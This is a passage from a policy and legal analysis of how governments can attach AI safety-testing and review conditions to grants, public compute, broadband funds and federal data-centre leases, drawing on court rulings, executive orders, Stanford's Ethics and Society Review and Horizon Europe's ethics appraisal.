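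The funder can reply that the clause covers only the funded model and that governments often require sellers to disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no fee" terms to mention that losing clients might still owe costs, because this was factual, uncontroversial information about the terms of his service. The reply therefore supports a clause that requires a company to report a test result, such as "the agent exploited 14 of 40 planted holes in the funder's test", but not one that requires it to state a judgement, such as "the agent is dangerous". *Zauderer* was also about advertising, and courts disagree about how far it extends. A cautious funder would collect the score and publish it itself, next to any comments from Osier, so that the company doesn't have to make a public statement.

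### Rulings on new conditions in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration began adding conditions about immigration enforcement, diversity programmes and gender to many federal awards. Several trial judges blocked the conditions, mostly because Congress had not authorised them.

In *King County v. Turner*, a judge in Seattle blocked certain conditions on local governments' housing and transport grants, finding that the agencies probably had no authority to impose them. In *California v. Department of Transportation*, a judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department could not make transport money depend on states' help with immigration enforcement. Another Rhode Island judge ruled similarly on emergency-management grants in *Illinois v. FEMA*, finding the conditions vague, coercive and unrelated to the purpose of the money. These rulings closely followed *Dole*. A condition that made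 road money depend on AI safety tests would probably fail too, because the tests are unrelated to the purpose of the money.

The ruling closest to AI research came in September 2025, when a judge in Boston found that the government had violated the First Amendment by cutting off about $2 billion in research funding to Harvard University after the university refused demands about its governance, hiring and the range of opinion on campus. Those demands covered far more of the university than the laboratories that held the grants.

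Appeals courts have ruled both for and against funders. In January 2026 the First Circuit upheld a ruling against a flat 15 per cent limit on overhead payments in National Institutes of Health grants, because Congress had banned such changes in its spending laws. In February the Fourth Circuit overturned an injunction against requiring recipients to certify that they run no diversity programmes that violate anti-discrimination law. On its face, that condition only required recipients to obey existing law. AI testing conditions usually require something that no law yet does, so the Fourth Circuit's decision would do little to support them.

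A recipient may also have to sue in two courts. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court indicated that recipients who want cancelled grants paid probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. Later that year, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, it let a challenge to the policy behind a set of cancellations stay in the ordinary federal courts. If an agency adopted an unlawful testing policy and then cancelled Osier's award under it, Osier might need one case against the policy and another for the money. The expense of two cases could be enough to make a small company accept a legally doubtful condition.

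### Broadband money and state AI laws

Funding conditions can discourage safety rules as well as promote them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to deny states that have them part of their federal broadband money. The order singled out laws that might unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose or report information, which made the compelled-speech objection a reason to withhold funds. It also called for other agencies to consider requiring states that receive discretionary grants to agree not to pass or enforce conflicting AI laws.

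The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that about $21 billion of the programme's $42.45 billion was still unspent in September 2026, and that guidance on using the unspent money must specify which states' AI laws disqualify them. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, had promised the guidance for the summer. It had still not appeared by 30 September, when six senators pressed for it, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The sums can be large for a small state. New Hampshire, for example, received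 $18.6 million for building networks and has nearly $200 million left for other uses.

Even without a published list, the threat gives a state legislature a reason to drop or weaken an AI bill. It is doubtful that the condition would survive in court. Congress created the programme to connect homes to the internet, which has little to do with laws on AI incident reporting. States also joined before anyone had mentioned such a condition, so they arguably lacked notice of it. And in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have tied new broadband money to a pause on state AI regulation. The government's best arguments are that the order applies only as far as the law allows and that leftover broadband money makes up a far smaller share of state budgets than Medicaid funding did.

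In a similar dispute over the same programme, California has already had to decide whether to accept the money. The grant terms of November 2025 include Condition 50, which restricts states from enforcing certain laws on broadband prices, service terms and net neutrality against funded providers and their affiliates. *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality* (Keith, 2026) reports a Benton Institute analysis which found that the restriction can extend to those companies' service outside the funded areas. Consumer groups urged California to refuse about $1.4 billion unless the federal government removed the condition. In November the state took the money but insisted that it still wanted to enforce its own rules, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). The state's objections did not sway the federal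 agency, according to the headline of an article published two days later, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

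## Testing conditions on public compute and federal sites

Funders are fairly free under the law to require safety tests of models that public resources helped to build. Two plans show what such a requirement could look like. In 2023 a group of AI policy researchers urged the British government to attach heavier duties to larger allocations of public compute. In January 2025 President Biden told US agencies to put testing terms into leases of federal land for AI data centres. President Trump revoked that order six months later, before the Energy Department had invited any bids.

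### Heavier duties for larger allocations

In the Future of Compute Review, an independent panel advised the British government to build an AI Research Resource. The panel recognised that compute-intensive AI carries new risks, but it discussed them in one short paragraph and made no practical recommendation on them. In response, Whittlestone and colleagues proposed measures including tiered access, under which only groups with large compute allocations would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review.

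The researchers chose compute as the trigger because it is concentrated in few places, easy to measure and hard to duplicate. They thought this made it easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent. They also argued that only a few projects involve high-risk AI development, so the government could monitor those and leave most research alone.

Another reason for tiers is that the cost of a test depends little on the size of the award. If a set of break-in tests costs $20,000 in staff time and computing, that is 2 per cent of Osier's $1 million allocation. For a doctoral student with 5,000 GPU-hours, worth $10,000 at the same price, it is twice the whole allocation.

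The four-page response doesn't specify where a tier should begin, who would carry out the reviews, or who chooses between a demonstration of responsible use and an outside review. If recipients choose, most will write their own account of how responsible they are, because that costs less and keeps outsiders away from the model. The top tier would then amount to self-certification. A funder that wants outsiders to examine its largest users' models has to require it.

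Recipients can also get round a tier that counts GPU-hours. If the outside review starts at 200,000 hours, three Osier employees could each apply for a third of the 500,000 hours and stay below the threshold. The funder can prevent this by adding up all the hours used for one model. A GPU-hour also represents more computation as chips improve. If next year's chips do twice as much work in an hour, Osier could put twice as much computation into its agent without moving up a tier. Counting the mathematical operations used in training avoids that problem, and a cluster's operator can estimate them from its job records.

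Small projects that start from a powerful model are harder to deal with. A student could download a model that cost its developer millions of dollars to train and use 2,000 GPU-hours to adapt it to write malicious software. This project would fall into the lowest tier, while a harmless weather model that needed a million GPU-hours would fall into the highest. A funder could also move any project meant to improve a dangerous ability up a tier, whatever its size. This rule would rely on applicants to describe their projects honestly, but it would at least catch careless applicants.

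Whittlestone and colleagues also wanted the AI Research Resource to give academics API access to leading companies' models, so that they could send requests to models running on the companies' machines. That would make compute an even poorer guide to risk, because a researcher could use a very capable model while using little of the cluster's time. Their other two ideas were that companies should report very large training runs, and perhaps later apply for a licence, and that compute providers should check who their largest customers are. Those duties would apply even to companies that use no public compute, so the government would need a statute or the companies' agreement to impose them.

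### Testing before publication

Davies and Vipra also recommend that governments explore conditions on the users of public compute, but mainly because they worry that private companies will capture the benefits of public spending. They suggest that facilities might require users to publish their findings and share their trained models, while still letting them sell products based on the work. They suggest safety testing as part of the same recommendation.

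The two requirements can conflict. Suppose Osier has to publish its agent's weights as soon as training ends and send in its test results a month later. If the tests show that the agent is good at breaking into hospital networks, nobody can recall the copies that other people have already downloaded. A funder that wants both tests and open models should require the tests before publication and let the recipient keep a model private after an alarming result. Otherwise the duty to publish is itself an outcome duty, and can force a release that the developer thinks unwise.

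Davies and Vipra warn that very restrictive conditions could deter valuable research, and they find that specific mechanisms for attaching conditions are still underdeveloped. They point out that many of the powers involved belong to research funders, universities and regulators. A supercomputing centre has staff who can keep thousands of chips running, but it may have nobody who can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was any good. This is presumably why Davies and Vipra want regulators and standards bodies to help with the testing requirements. They also propose independent advisory bodies to manage and allocate public compute, with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies. Such a body could choose the tests too, which would make it harder for one large company to steer the choice towards tests its own models pass.

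Existing duties fall far short of this. Even the National Research Platform's duty to report security breaches is meant to protect shared machines from intruders, and it may not apply when a model that a user trained on those machines later causes harm elsewhere.

### The lease terms in Executive Order 14141

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025. It told the defence and energy secretaries each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres, meaning centres able to train a model at or near the best of the day. The companies would pay for everything, including the fair market value of the land. In return, they would get a site the government had already screened and could apply for the federal permits needed to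 build there.

Safety first came up at the application stage. The order told the two departments to ask applicants what AI training they planned to do at the site and how they would secure it. It also listed "safety and security measures" among the criteria for choosing the winners. The winners' leases would then contain a series of terms set out in section 4(h) of the order, and three of those dealt directly with the risks of AI models:

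- Term (iv) required companies to follow security standards that protected the property at the site, including model weights.
- Term (v) required them to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on joint research and evaluations.
- Term (vii) required them to help the government assess, at regular intervals, what the models developed on federal sites meant for national security.

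The table sets out what each term settled by itself.

| Part | Security standards (iv) | Evaluation memorandum (v) | Recurring assessments (vii) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The leaseholder | Leaseholders that own or operate a frontier AI data centre | Leaseholders that own or operate any AI data centre on a federal site |
| Activity it covers | Developing, acquiring, modifying, using or storing weights and other property at the site | Developing, acquiring, modifying, running or storing models at the site | Developing models on federal sites |
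| Trigger | Having such property at the site | Owning or operating the centre | The passage of time |
| Required act | Follow standards that the Commerce Department identifies | Sign the memorandum | Work with the government on the assessments |
| Who receives the result | Not stated | The AI Safety Institute, by implication | The federal government, with no agency named |
| Deadline | Not stated | Not stated | "Regularly recurring", with no interval |
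| Consequence of breach | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The evaluation memorandum covered far more models than the recurring assessments did. It applied even to a model that someone only ran or stored at the site, such as a chatbot that a company had trained in another state. It could also have covered small companies' models, even if those companies had never dealt with the government, because a separate term of the order required leaseholders to plan how they would offer spare computing to start-ups. If Osier had trained its agent on some of that computing, the agent would have counted as a model developed at the site, although Osier had signed neither the lease nor the memorandum.

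None of the three terms expressly required a company to report an incident, even a theft of model weights. The security standards might have included such a requirement once the Commerce Department chose them.

### Who would choose the tests, and when

The order directed the Commerce Department to identify the security standards through NIST and the AI Safety Institute, after consulting the defence and energy secretaries and the Director of National Intelligence. It specified only that the evaluations would be collaborative research assessing "national-security or other significant risks", so the institute and the company would have had to negotiate the choice of tests. The company would have known much more about its own model than the institute did, and the government would have been reluctant to delay a data centre it had described as vital to national security.

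The order didn't require evaluation before a model's release. A company could have signed the memorandum, trained a model, released it and offered it to the institute six months later without breaching the order's wording. The phrase "regularly recurring" is just as loose, because it covers assessments held every month or every three years.

The terms also set no consequences for a bad test result. If the institute had found that a model trained on leased land could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the developer would not have had to delay the release, fix the model or warn anyone. Apart from the security standards, the terms therefore imposed only light procedural duties.

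The order was much firmer on other subjects. Leaseholders had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour, and they had to limit the involvement of any investor to whom the secretaries objected on national-security grounds. Because these terms required specific outcomes, the vagueness of the testing terms appears deliberate.

There were good reasons to leave some details out. A data centre may operate for ten years or more, a list of tests written in January 2025 would soon have been out of date, and a memorandum is easier to rewrite than a lease. The two departments also had until 30 June 2025 to work out how the leases would operate, so they had time to add dates and penalties.

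But memoranda of understanding are often not legally binding. A company might have satisfied the lease by signing a memorandum that committed it to almost nothing. Once the lease was signed and construction had begun, the company would have had little reason to agree to anything stricter. The order could have reduced this risk by setting the terms that don't go out of date, such as when the institute gets access and whether it may choose its own tests, and leaving only the content of the tests to the memorandum.

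The secretaries could also have dropped the terms altogether. The order told them to require the terms only as far as this was consistent with their legal authority and with national defence, national security or the public interest. A secretary who thought an evaluation memorandum would deter the best applicants could have argued for leaving it out.

### Voluntary agreements with the AI Safety Institute

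The memorandum in the order resembled those the AI Safety Institute already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute announced those memoranda in August 2024, and they gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release.

A lease term applies only to the leased site, so a developer could avoid it by training its most sensitive model on private land. A voluntary agreement can cover a model wherever the company trains it, but the company loses little except goodwill if it lets the agreement lapse. Under a lease, the company can't abandon the evaluations while it keeps the site.

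Using both is probably best. If a developer already gives the institute early access to its models, a lease term requiring the same access adds almost no burden, and it protects the government if the company's management changes its mind. The lease should refer to the institute "or its successor" because these bodies change, as when the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

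### Revocation and the new search for sites

The Energy Department seems to have moved away from the testing terms before President Trump revoked them. President Biden's Executive Order 14141 required it to invite bids by 31 March 2025. Instead, its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), published in April, asked companies and the public for their views on 16 possible sites. The notice kept the order's timetable almost unchanged, with construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027. It also suggested that leases could make companies pay for construction, operation and the grid upgrades they needed, as the order had required.

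The possible lease terms described in the notice did not include an evaluation agreement. Its questions about contracts covered lease length and electricity tariffs, and its questions about challenges mentioned physical security and cybersecurity. The closest it came to testing was a question about whether any scientific fields needed benchmarking and support from the department's scientists. Such work could be useful for research, but it has little to do with finding out whether a model is dangerous.

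On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which revoked the Biden order. The new order aims to speed up data centre construction by easing federal rules. It tells the Energy and Interior departments to authorise the use of suitable sites and the Defense Department to lease land on military bases. It doesn't require any company to test a model or open one to evaluators.

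The order also tells the Commerce Department to launch financial support for large data centre projects, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. This support carries no safety condition either. But a grant or a cheap loan would give the government more bargaining power than land does, because the company could not get the same terms from a private source.

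The revocation ended the instruction to seek testing terms but did not reduce any department's power to lease land. That power comes from statutes such as the Atomic Energy Act, and the new order states that it does not impair agencies' legal authority. The Energy Department could therefore still negotiate a testing term if the leasing statute allows it. Because a lease is not a grant, the Uniform Guidance's remedies would not apply, so the lease would have to state what happens after a breach.

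### What the department asked of bidders

The day after the revocation, the Department of Energy chose four sites, according to its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025): Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It invited bids for Idaho in September and for the other three by early November.

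In *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), the Department of Energy said it would judge bids for the Paducah site on technological readiness, financial viability and detailed plans for obtaining permits. *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, a guide for potential bidders by the law firm Perkins Coie, gives the same criteria for all four sites. Neither document mentions a safety test, an evaluation agreement or a duty to report AI incidents.

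Other lawyers describe the Idaho competition similarly. McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* that the department would look favourably on bids that combined a data centre with new nuclear power. Hogan Lovells reports in *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* that officials at a meeting for potential bidders stressed fast construction, secure financing and experienced partners.

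All of these are summaries of much longer documents, so they could have left out a testing clause. That seems unlikely, because a duty to open a secret model to government testers would matter enormously to these law firms' clients, and a lawyer who found one would probably have mentioned it.

The department may also have felt unable to ask for much in return, because it was offering little besides land. Hogan Lovells reports that companies at the Idaho site would not be able to use the department's electricity network or water rights, and would have to arrange their own fibre connection. The department offered no funding either. A company that disliked a testing clause could have looked for private land instead and faced many of the same costs.

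Federal land has some advantages over private land. Perkins Coie notes that the department had already studied parts of the Idaho site for new nuclear reactors and done much of the permitting. Hogan Lovells says officials planned to exempt many of the chosen projects from long environmental reviews. If a company can start building a year earlier on federal land, it might well accept a month of outside testing in exchange.

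By January 2026, the Department of Energy had temporarily paused all its invitations for AI and energy projects on its land while it reviewed them, according to its notice on the Oak Ridge competition, *Request for Proposals* (2026). By July it was choosing companies again. It selected the engineering contractor Amentum for Savannah River and the investment firm Brookfield Asset Management for Paducah, and it had already announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center and gas power complex* (2026).

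MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* reports that the selection only opened lease negotiations, and that the project still needed permits and had to pass safety and security reviews. Those reviews probably concern the building and its power plant, which is due to run on natural gas at first and nuclear energy later. At that stage the department could still have proposed a lease term on testing the models that developers would train there.

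### When the leaseholder is not the developer

A well-written testing clause could still fail if it binds the wrong company. Brookfield invests in property, energy and data centre services. In July 2026 it was still talking to the commercial partners that might use the space at Paducah, according to WTOP News. If one of them trains a dangerous model there, Brookfield will own the building but not the model, and it probably won't have the right to inspect the weights or hand them to the government.

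Executive Order 14141 had the same weakness. It allowed one company to own a data centre and another to operate it, but its lease terms bound only private companies with a contract with the Defense or Energy Department. A developer that rented chips from a leaseholder would have had no such contract. The leaseholder could have signed the evaluation memorandum in good faith and then found that the developer refused to cooperate.

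The government can solve this by making the leaseholder pass the duty on. A clause might read:

> The leaseholder may rent computing at this site to a developer only if the developer agrees in writing to give the government's testing institute 30 days' access to any model it trains wholly or partly here, before releasing the model. If a developer breaks this agreement, the leaseholder must stop renting to it for a year. If the leaseholder does not, the department may withhold land for the next phase of construction.

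This clause settles most of the points that the Biden order left open. The institute gets access before release and chooses its own tests during the 30 days, and both companies know the consequences of a breach. The developer can still release the model when the 30 days end, whatever the test results. The clause doesn't cover models that a tenant only runs at the site, so that an ordinary business using another company's chatbot there doesn't have to arrange an evaluation.

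Brookfield would have good reason to resist such a clause. It estimates that the Paducah complex will cost $100 billion, with 30 per cent spent on building the data centre and its power supply and the rest on equipment. An owner with that much money at stake needs large tenants, and those that dislike the clause can rent elsewhere. This objection is weaker if the tenants are developers that already give government testers early access. It would be strongest if nearby landlords offered the same chips without the clause, and the government could weaken it by putting the same term into every federal lease.

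The penalty has to be one that the department would use. Nobody would believe a threat to end the lease. In July the department expected the Paducah project to create about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026), and no energy secretary is likely to close a project of that size because one tenant released a model a week early. Delaying the next phase is a much more credible penalty, and it suits Savannah River, where the department plans a phased lease.

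That penalty also weakens with time. McDonald and colleagues describe three lease periods at the Idaho site: 6 to 18 months for development, one or two years for construction, and at least ten years for operation. Once the last building is finished, the department has no more land to withhold, and most of the models trained at the site will come after that. The department would then have to rely on the formal review before lease renewal, which could be many years away. A smaller penalty that applies throughout the lease, such as higher rent for each month the leaseholder keeps renting to a developer in breach, would let the department respond to breaches before that review.

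The department could also pay for the access instead of demanding it. Companies at the Idaho site will mostly pay rent in cash, but McDonald and colleagues report that tenants may offer contributions in kind. A leaseholder could offer computing time for the government's own safety tests, or arrange for its tenants to open their models to evaluators, and pay less rent in return. The government would have to estimate what a month of access is worth, which is hard. But access written into the lease would be as binding as the rent, and a company that had chosen the bargain would have less reason to fight it later.

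## Review and monitoring conditions on AI research grants

The Energy Department has less to withhold from a leaseholder as construction proceeds. A research funder that reviews a project's risks before paying anything can still withhold the whole award. Stanford University conducts such reviews for some of its own AI grants, and the European Union conducts them for research in every field. Since there is usually no model to test before an award, reviewers must rely on the applicant's plans.

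### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

US universities have institutional review boards, committees that protect people who take part in research. Under federal policy, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so an AI project with no human participants often gets no ethics review. In 2020, a group of Stanford academics set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it covered 41 proposals that the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI wanted to fund.

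Each applicant writes a statement, usually about a page long, that describes the project's risks to society, to particular groups and to other parts of the world, and then explains which design decisions will reduce them. The reviewers added the requirement to explain design decisions because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders' criteria generally mention only benefits, which leaves applicants little incentive to bring up harms.

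The institute judges scientific merit first and sends the panel only the proposals it would like to fund. At least two academics read each proposal, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, then either clears a proposal or asks the researchers to respond. The institute holds the money until the review is over. The panel may recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

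In the first year the panel sent back all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller seed grants, or 16 of 41 proposals, but it eventually supported every one.

The commitments the panel obtained varied in strength. One team planned to build AI tutors for schools, and the panel asked whether they would replace teachers. The researchers committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present. This rules out tutors meant to work without a teacher, so it is closer to an outcome duty than a process duty, even though the researchers proposed it themselves. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch staff. The panel accepted measures to protect the data and a promise to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper, though an employer could buy the sensor without reading the papers.

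### What the Stanford researchers changed

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the seed projects, and 23 of the 35 responded. Of these, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced their project's design. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from 37 to 77 per cent, according to Stanford's centre for behavioural science (CASBS). All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37 per cent of those whose proposals the panel had cleared at once would do so only if the funder required it.

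The interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Of 16 researchers, four could name something specific they had changed. One engineering team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their work to name a change but expected the review to shape it, and five thought the review had changed nothing. The last said the review might have made a difference if it had come before the team collected its data, because the panel's concerns were about data collection.

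These findings come from one university and rely on what researchers said about themselves. Nobody measured their attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of review. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. Nobody has checked whether the reviewed projects caused less harm than similar projects elsewhere.

The review has since grown to cover more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the US National Science Foundation. The panels and applicants had raised bias as a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. The people who run the review wrote the letter. Its figures count the risks raised, so they can't show whether any safeguard worked.

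The letter describes one case in which early review caught a serious danger. A team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether a new chemical is toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The reviewers then began work on a framework to prevent the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

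Stanford's institute is a university funder, but a government could copy the process for grants or for compute programmes such as the National AI Research Resource. The main burden is the time reviewers spend. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that staff or junior researchers could screen out about half the proposals before professors read them, because many carry little risk.

### The ethics appraisal in Horizon Europe

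Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, runs a much larger review. The University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) and a set of briefing slides by Fernandez-Ranada (2026), *Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, describe the steps:

1. **Self-assessment.** Applicants complete a table of possible ethics issues, including AI and the misuse of results. If they tick any box, they explain how they will deal with the issue.
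2. **Screening.** Ethics experts check the shortlisted proposals. They can clear a proposal, require an independent ethics adviser or later check, or send it for a full assessment.
3. **Assessment.** At least four outside experts examine proposals with serious or complex issues before anyone signs the grant agreement. They can clear a proposal, set requirements or ask for more information. They can declare it unacceptable only after a second assessment, and the EU then cannot fund it.
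4. **Grant agreement.** The experts' requirements become deliverables, meaning items that the recipient must hand over by a set date.
5. **Later checks.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, can carry out ethics checks, reviews and audits during the project.

The applicant's answers can become binding too. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* says that these answers become part of the grant agreement and that the Commission may later check whether the recipient has kept to them. As with Osier's safety plan, this gives a cautious applicant a reason to promise as little as possible.

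Recipients should also tell the funder about any substantial new ethics issue that arises during the project. The standard wording quoted in the Ljubljana guide sets no deadline for this and doesn't define "substantial".

### How Horizon Europe treats AI projects

The appraisal described in *Horizon Europe Research Ethics* (Karatzas, 2022) splits the risks of an AI project between different reviewers. In the self-assessment, applicants must say whether a system could stigmatise or discriminate against people and explain how they will prevent this. The slides suggest checking algorithms for bias during development, for example by changing only a person's sex and seeing whether the system's answer changes. A separate security screening covers research that criminals or terrorists could adapt. Scientific experts judge whether the proposed system is technically robust.

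If Osier applied for a Horizon Europe grant, the ethics experts would probably spend most of their time on bias and human oversight, while the security screening would cover its agent's ability to break into networks. This division lets specialists review what they know best, but they could miss a danger that spans several categories. None of the steps automatically requires the recipient to test a finished model for dangerous abilities. An assessment panel could make such a test a requirement of the grant agreement, and probably should for a project like Osier's.

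### What is known about the European results

Ethics conditions became much rarer after the EU simplified its ethics appraisal for Horizon Europe so that only projects with serious or complex issues would face the full process. The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) reports that 14,969 funded projects went through the appraisal. Experts cleared 90.6 per cent of them without ethics conditions, compared with 44 per cent under the previous programme, Horizon 2020.

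Either the old process imposed thousands of unnecessary requirements, or the new one misses problems that the old one would have caught. The Commission can't tell which, because it doesn't monitor the quality of the appraisals. It reports that it is not aware of any increase in relevant incidents, but this is weak reassurance because it may not hear about them.

Studies of Horizon 2020 differ on how much outside experts add. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, found that experts identified more than twice as many ethics issues as applicants did across research fellowships, training networks and European Research Council grants. In the physical sciences and engineering, which included information science, experts identified more than three times as many. But De Waele, Wizel and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics appraisal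 procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*, found only slight differences between applicants' and reviewers' awareness of ethics issues.

The two studies may disagree partly because they examined different sets of proposals. Buljan and colleagues analysed only the 4,936 proposals to which experts had attached conditions, where applicants were most likely to have missed something. De Waele and colleagues drew on all the proposals submitted to the fellowship and training schemes. But those 4,936 made up 58 per cent of the proposals selected for funding, so gaps between what applicants declared and what experts flagged were common. Buljan and colleagues conclude that many applicants are unaware of the ethics issues their research raises. Neither study was specifically about AI.

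Buljan and colleagues also show that a review before the award can lead to requirements that are due long afterwards. More than 99 per cent of the requirements for fellowships and training networks were due after the grant agreement, compared with 26 per cent for European Research Council grants. Later deadlines let a project start sooner, but someone then has to check that the recipient has met the requirements.

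Outsiders find it hard to do that checking. *Automation on the Move* (Chiusi, 2024) reports that AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, spent more than a year trying to assess the methods and ethics of EU-funded projects on automating border security, and failed.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

The US government has no comparable review for AI in its grants. In its memo on competitive grants, the Federation of American Scientists proposes to build one from four measures:

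- Applicants would disclose how they plan to use AI, in more detail if the use is likely to be high-risk.
- Agencies would assess the AI risks before making an award, under a requirement written into the Uniform Guidance.
- Recipients would report incidents after the award.
- Congress would require agencies to cut off recipients that broke the AI terms repeatedly or egregiously.

Agencies with the authority to do so could also reclaim money or keep lists of banned recipients. The Federation suggests a dispute procedure so that recipients can contest penalties.

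The one-sentence incident-reporting proposal doesn't define an incident or specify who would report it, to whom or by when, so an agency would have to write almost the whole clause. The disclosure rule also needs adapting for projects that build AI models. It would make sense for a housing authority that might otherwise buy facial recognition cameras without mentioning them, but everyone already knows that Osier is using AI. It would be more useful for Osier to disclose which existing model it is starting from, what data it will train on and what dangerous abilities the agent might acquire.

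Disclosure also depends on reviewers who can tell when an applicant is exaggerating or leaving something out. The Federation warns that many grant judges aren't AI experts, and wants agencies to borrow or hire people who are. Agencies also need to check that grantees meet their conditions. In one of the Federation's examples, senators found that the Justice Department had failed to check whether police forces' use of AI complied with civil rights laws, although their grants already required this. Even when an agency finds a breach of that kind, it rarely withholds money.

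When the memo appeared, the policies implementing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI exempted grant spending from their safeguards. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Office of Management and Budget replaced its main policy on agencies' use of AI that April, so the exemption belongs to a superseded policy. Grant spending probably still falls outside the safeguards, because the newer policy is also about AI that agencies themselves use, which would not ordinarily include a model that a grant recipient builds for its own purposes.

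### Review before the award, at a milestone and before release

The Stanford reviewers could spot the danger in the toxicity algorithm because it followed from the algorithm's purpose. Other dangers appear only during training. Even if nobody at Osier intends its agent to break into networks, an agent that learns to find and fix security holes may also learn to exploit them. Reviewers can't tell from a proposal how good the agent will become at exploiting them.

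In a later review, reviewers can examine a real model, but changes are more expensive by then. Suppose they decide that Osier shouldn't train its agent on a certain collection of working break-in programs, and that the only reliable remedy is to restart training without it. The table shows how the timing would affect the cost, at $2 a GPU-hour.

| Date of review | What reviewers can examine | What they may miss | Compute lost by starting again | What the funder can still withhold |
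|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the award | Purpose, planned data and proposed safeguards | Abilities that appear during training | None | The whole award |
| After 250,000 GPU-hours | A half-trained agent | Abilities that appear in the second half | $500,000 | The second half of the award |
| Before release | The finished agent | Uses and added tools that nobody has yet tried | $1 million | Future awards |

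Review before the award is best for catching problems in a project's design, such as whose data it uses or whom a successful product would put at risk. Bernstein and colleagues argue that researchers should consider these problems before they settle on their data, models and methods. The Stanford team that had already collected its data shows the drawback of waiting. The funder can limit the work of review by looking only at proposals it is likely to fund, as Stanford and the EU do.

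A milestone review is more useful for long or expensive projects. If Osier's half-trained agent exploits 12 of the 40 planted holes, the company can add safeguards or change its training data before it uses the remaining 250,000 hours. A low score is less informative, and treating it as final clearance would be a serious mistake, because an agent that exploits two holes at the halfway point could exploit 14 by the end.

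Only a review shortly before release examines something close to what the public will get. If a funder can pay for only one review of dangerous abilities, this is the one to keep. The design is harder to change by then, but Osier could still, without retraining the agent, limit who uses it, monitor what they do with it or remove some of its tools.

Academic publishing offers a rough comparison, because conferences review research when it is nearly finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally on ethical grounds in 2021 and rejected one. Studies before that paper had not examined whether conference ethics reviews shaped the research itself. A conference also controls only whether it publishes the paper, and the researchers may already have put their model online.

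Review before the award works best when combined with later tests. The funder can use a short statement to identify the few projects that need testing, then write the later tests into their awards. Osier would then know from the start that it had to run break-in tests at the halfway point and again before release. A project to improve weather forecasts might need nothing beyond the short statement.

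### Whether review becomes paperwork

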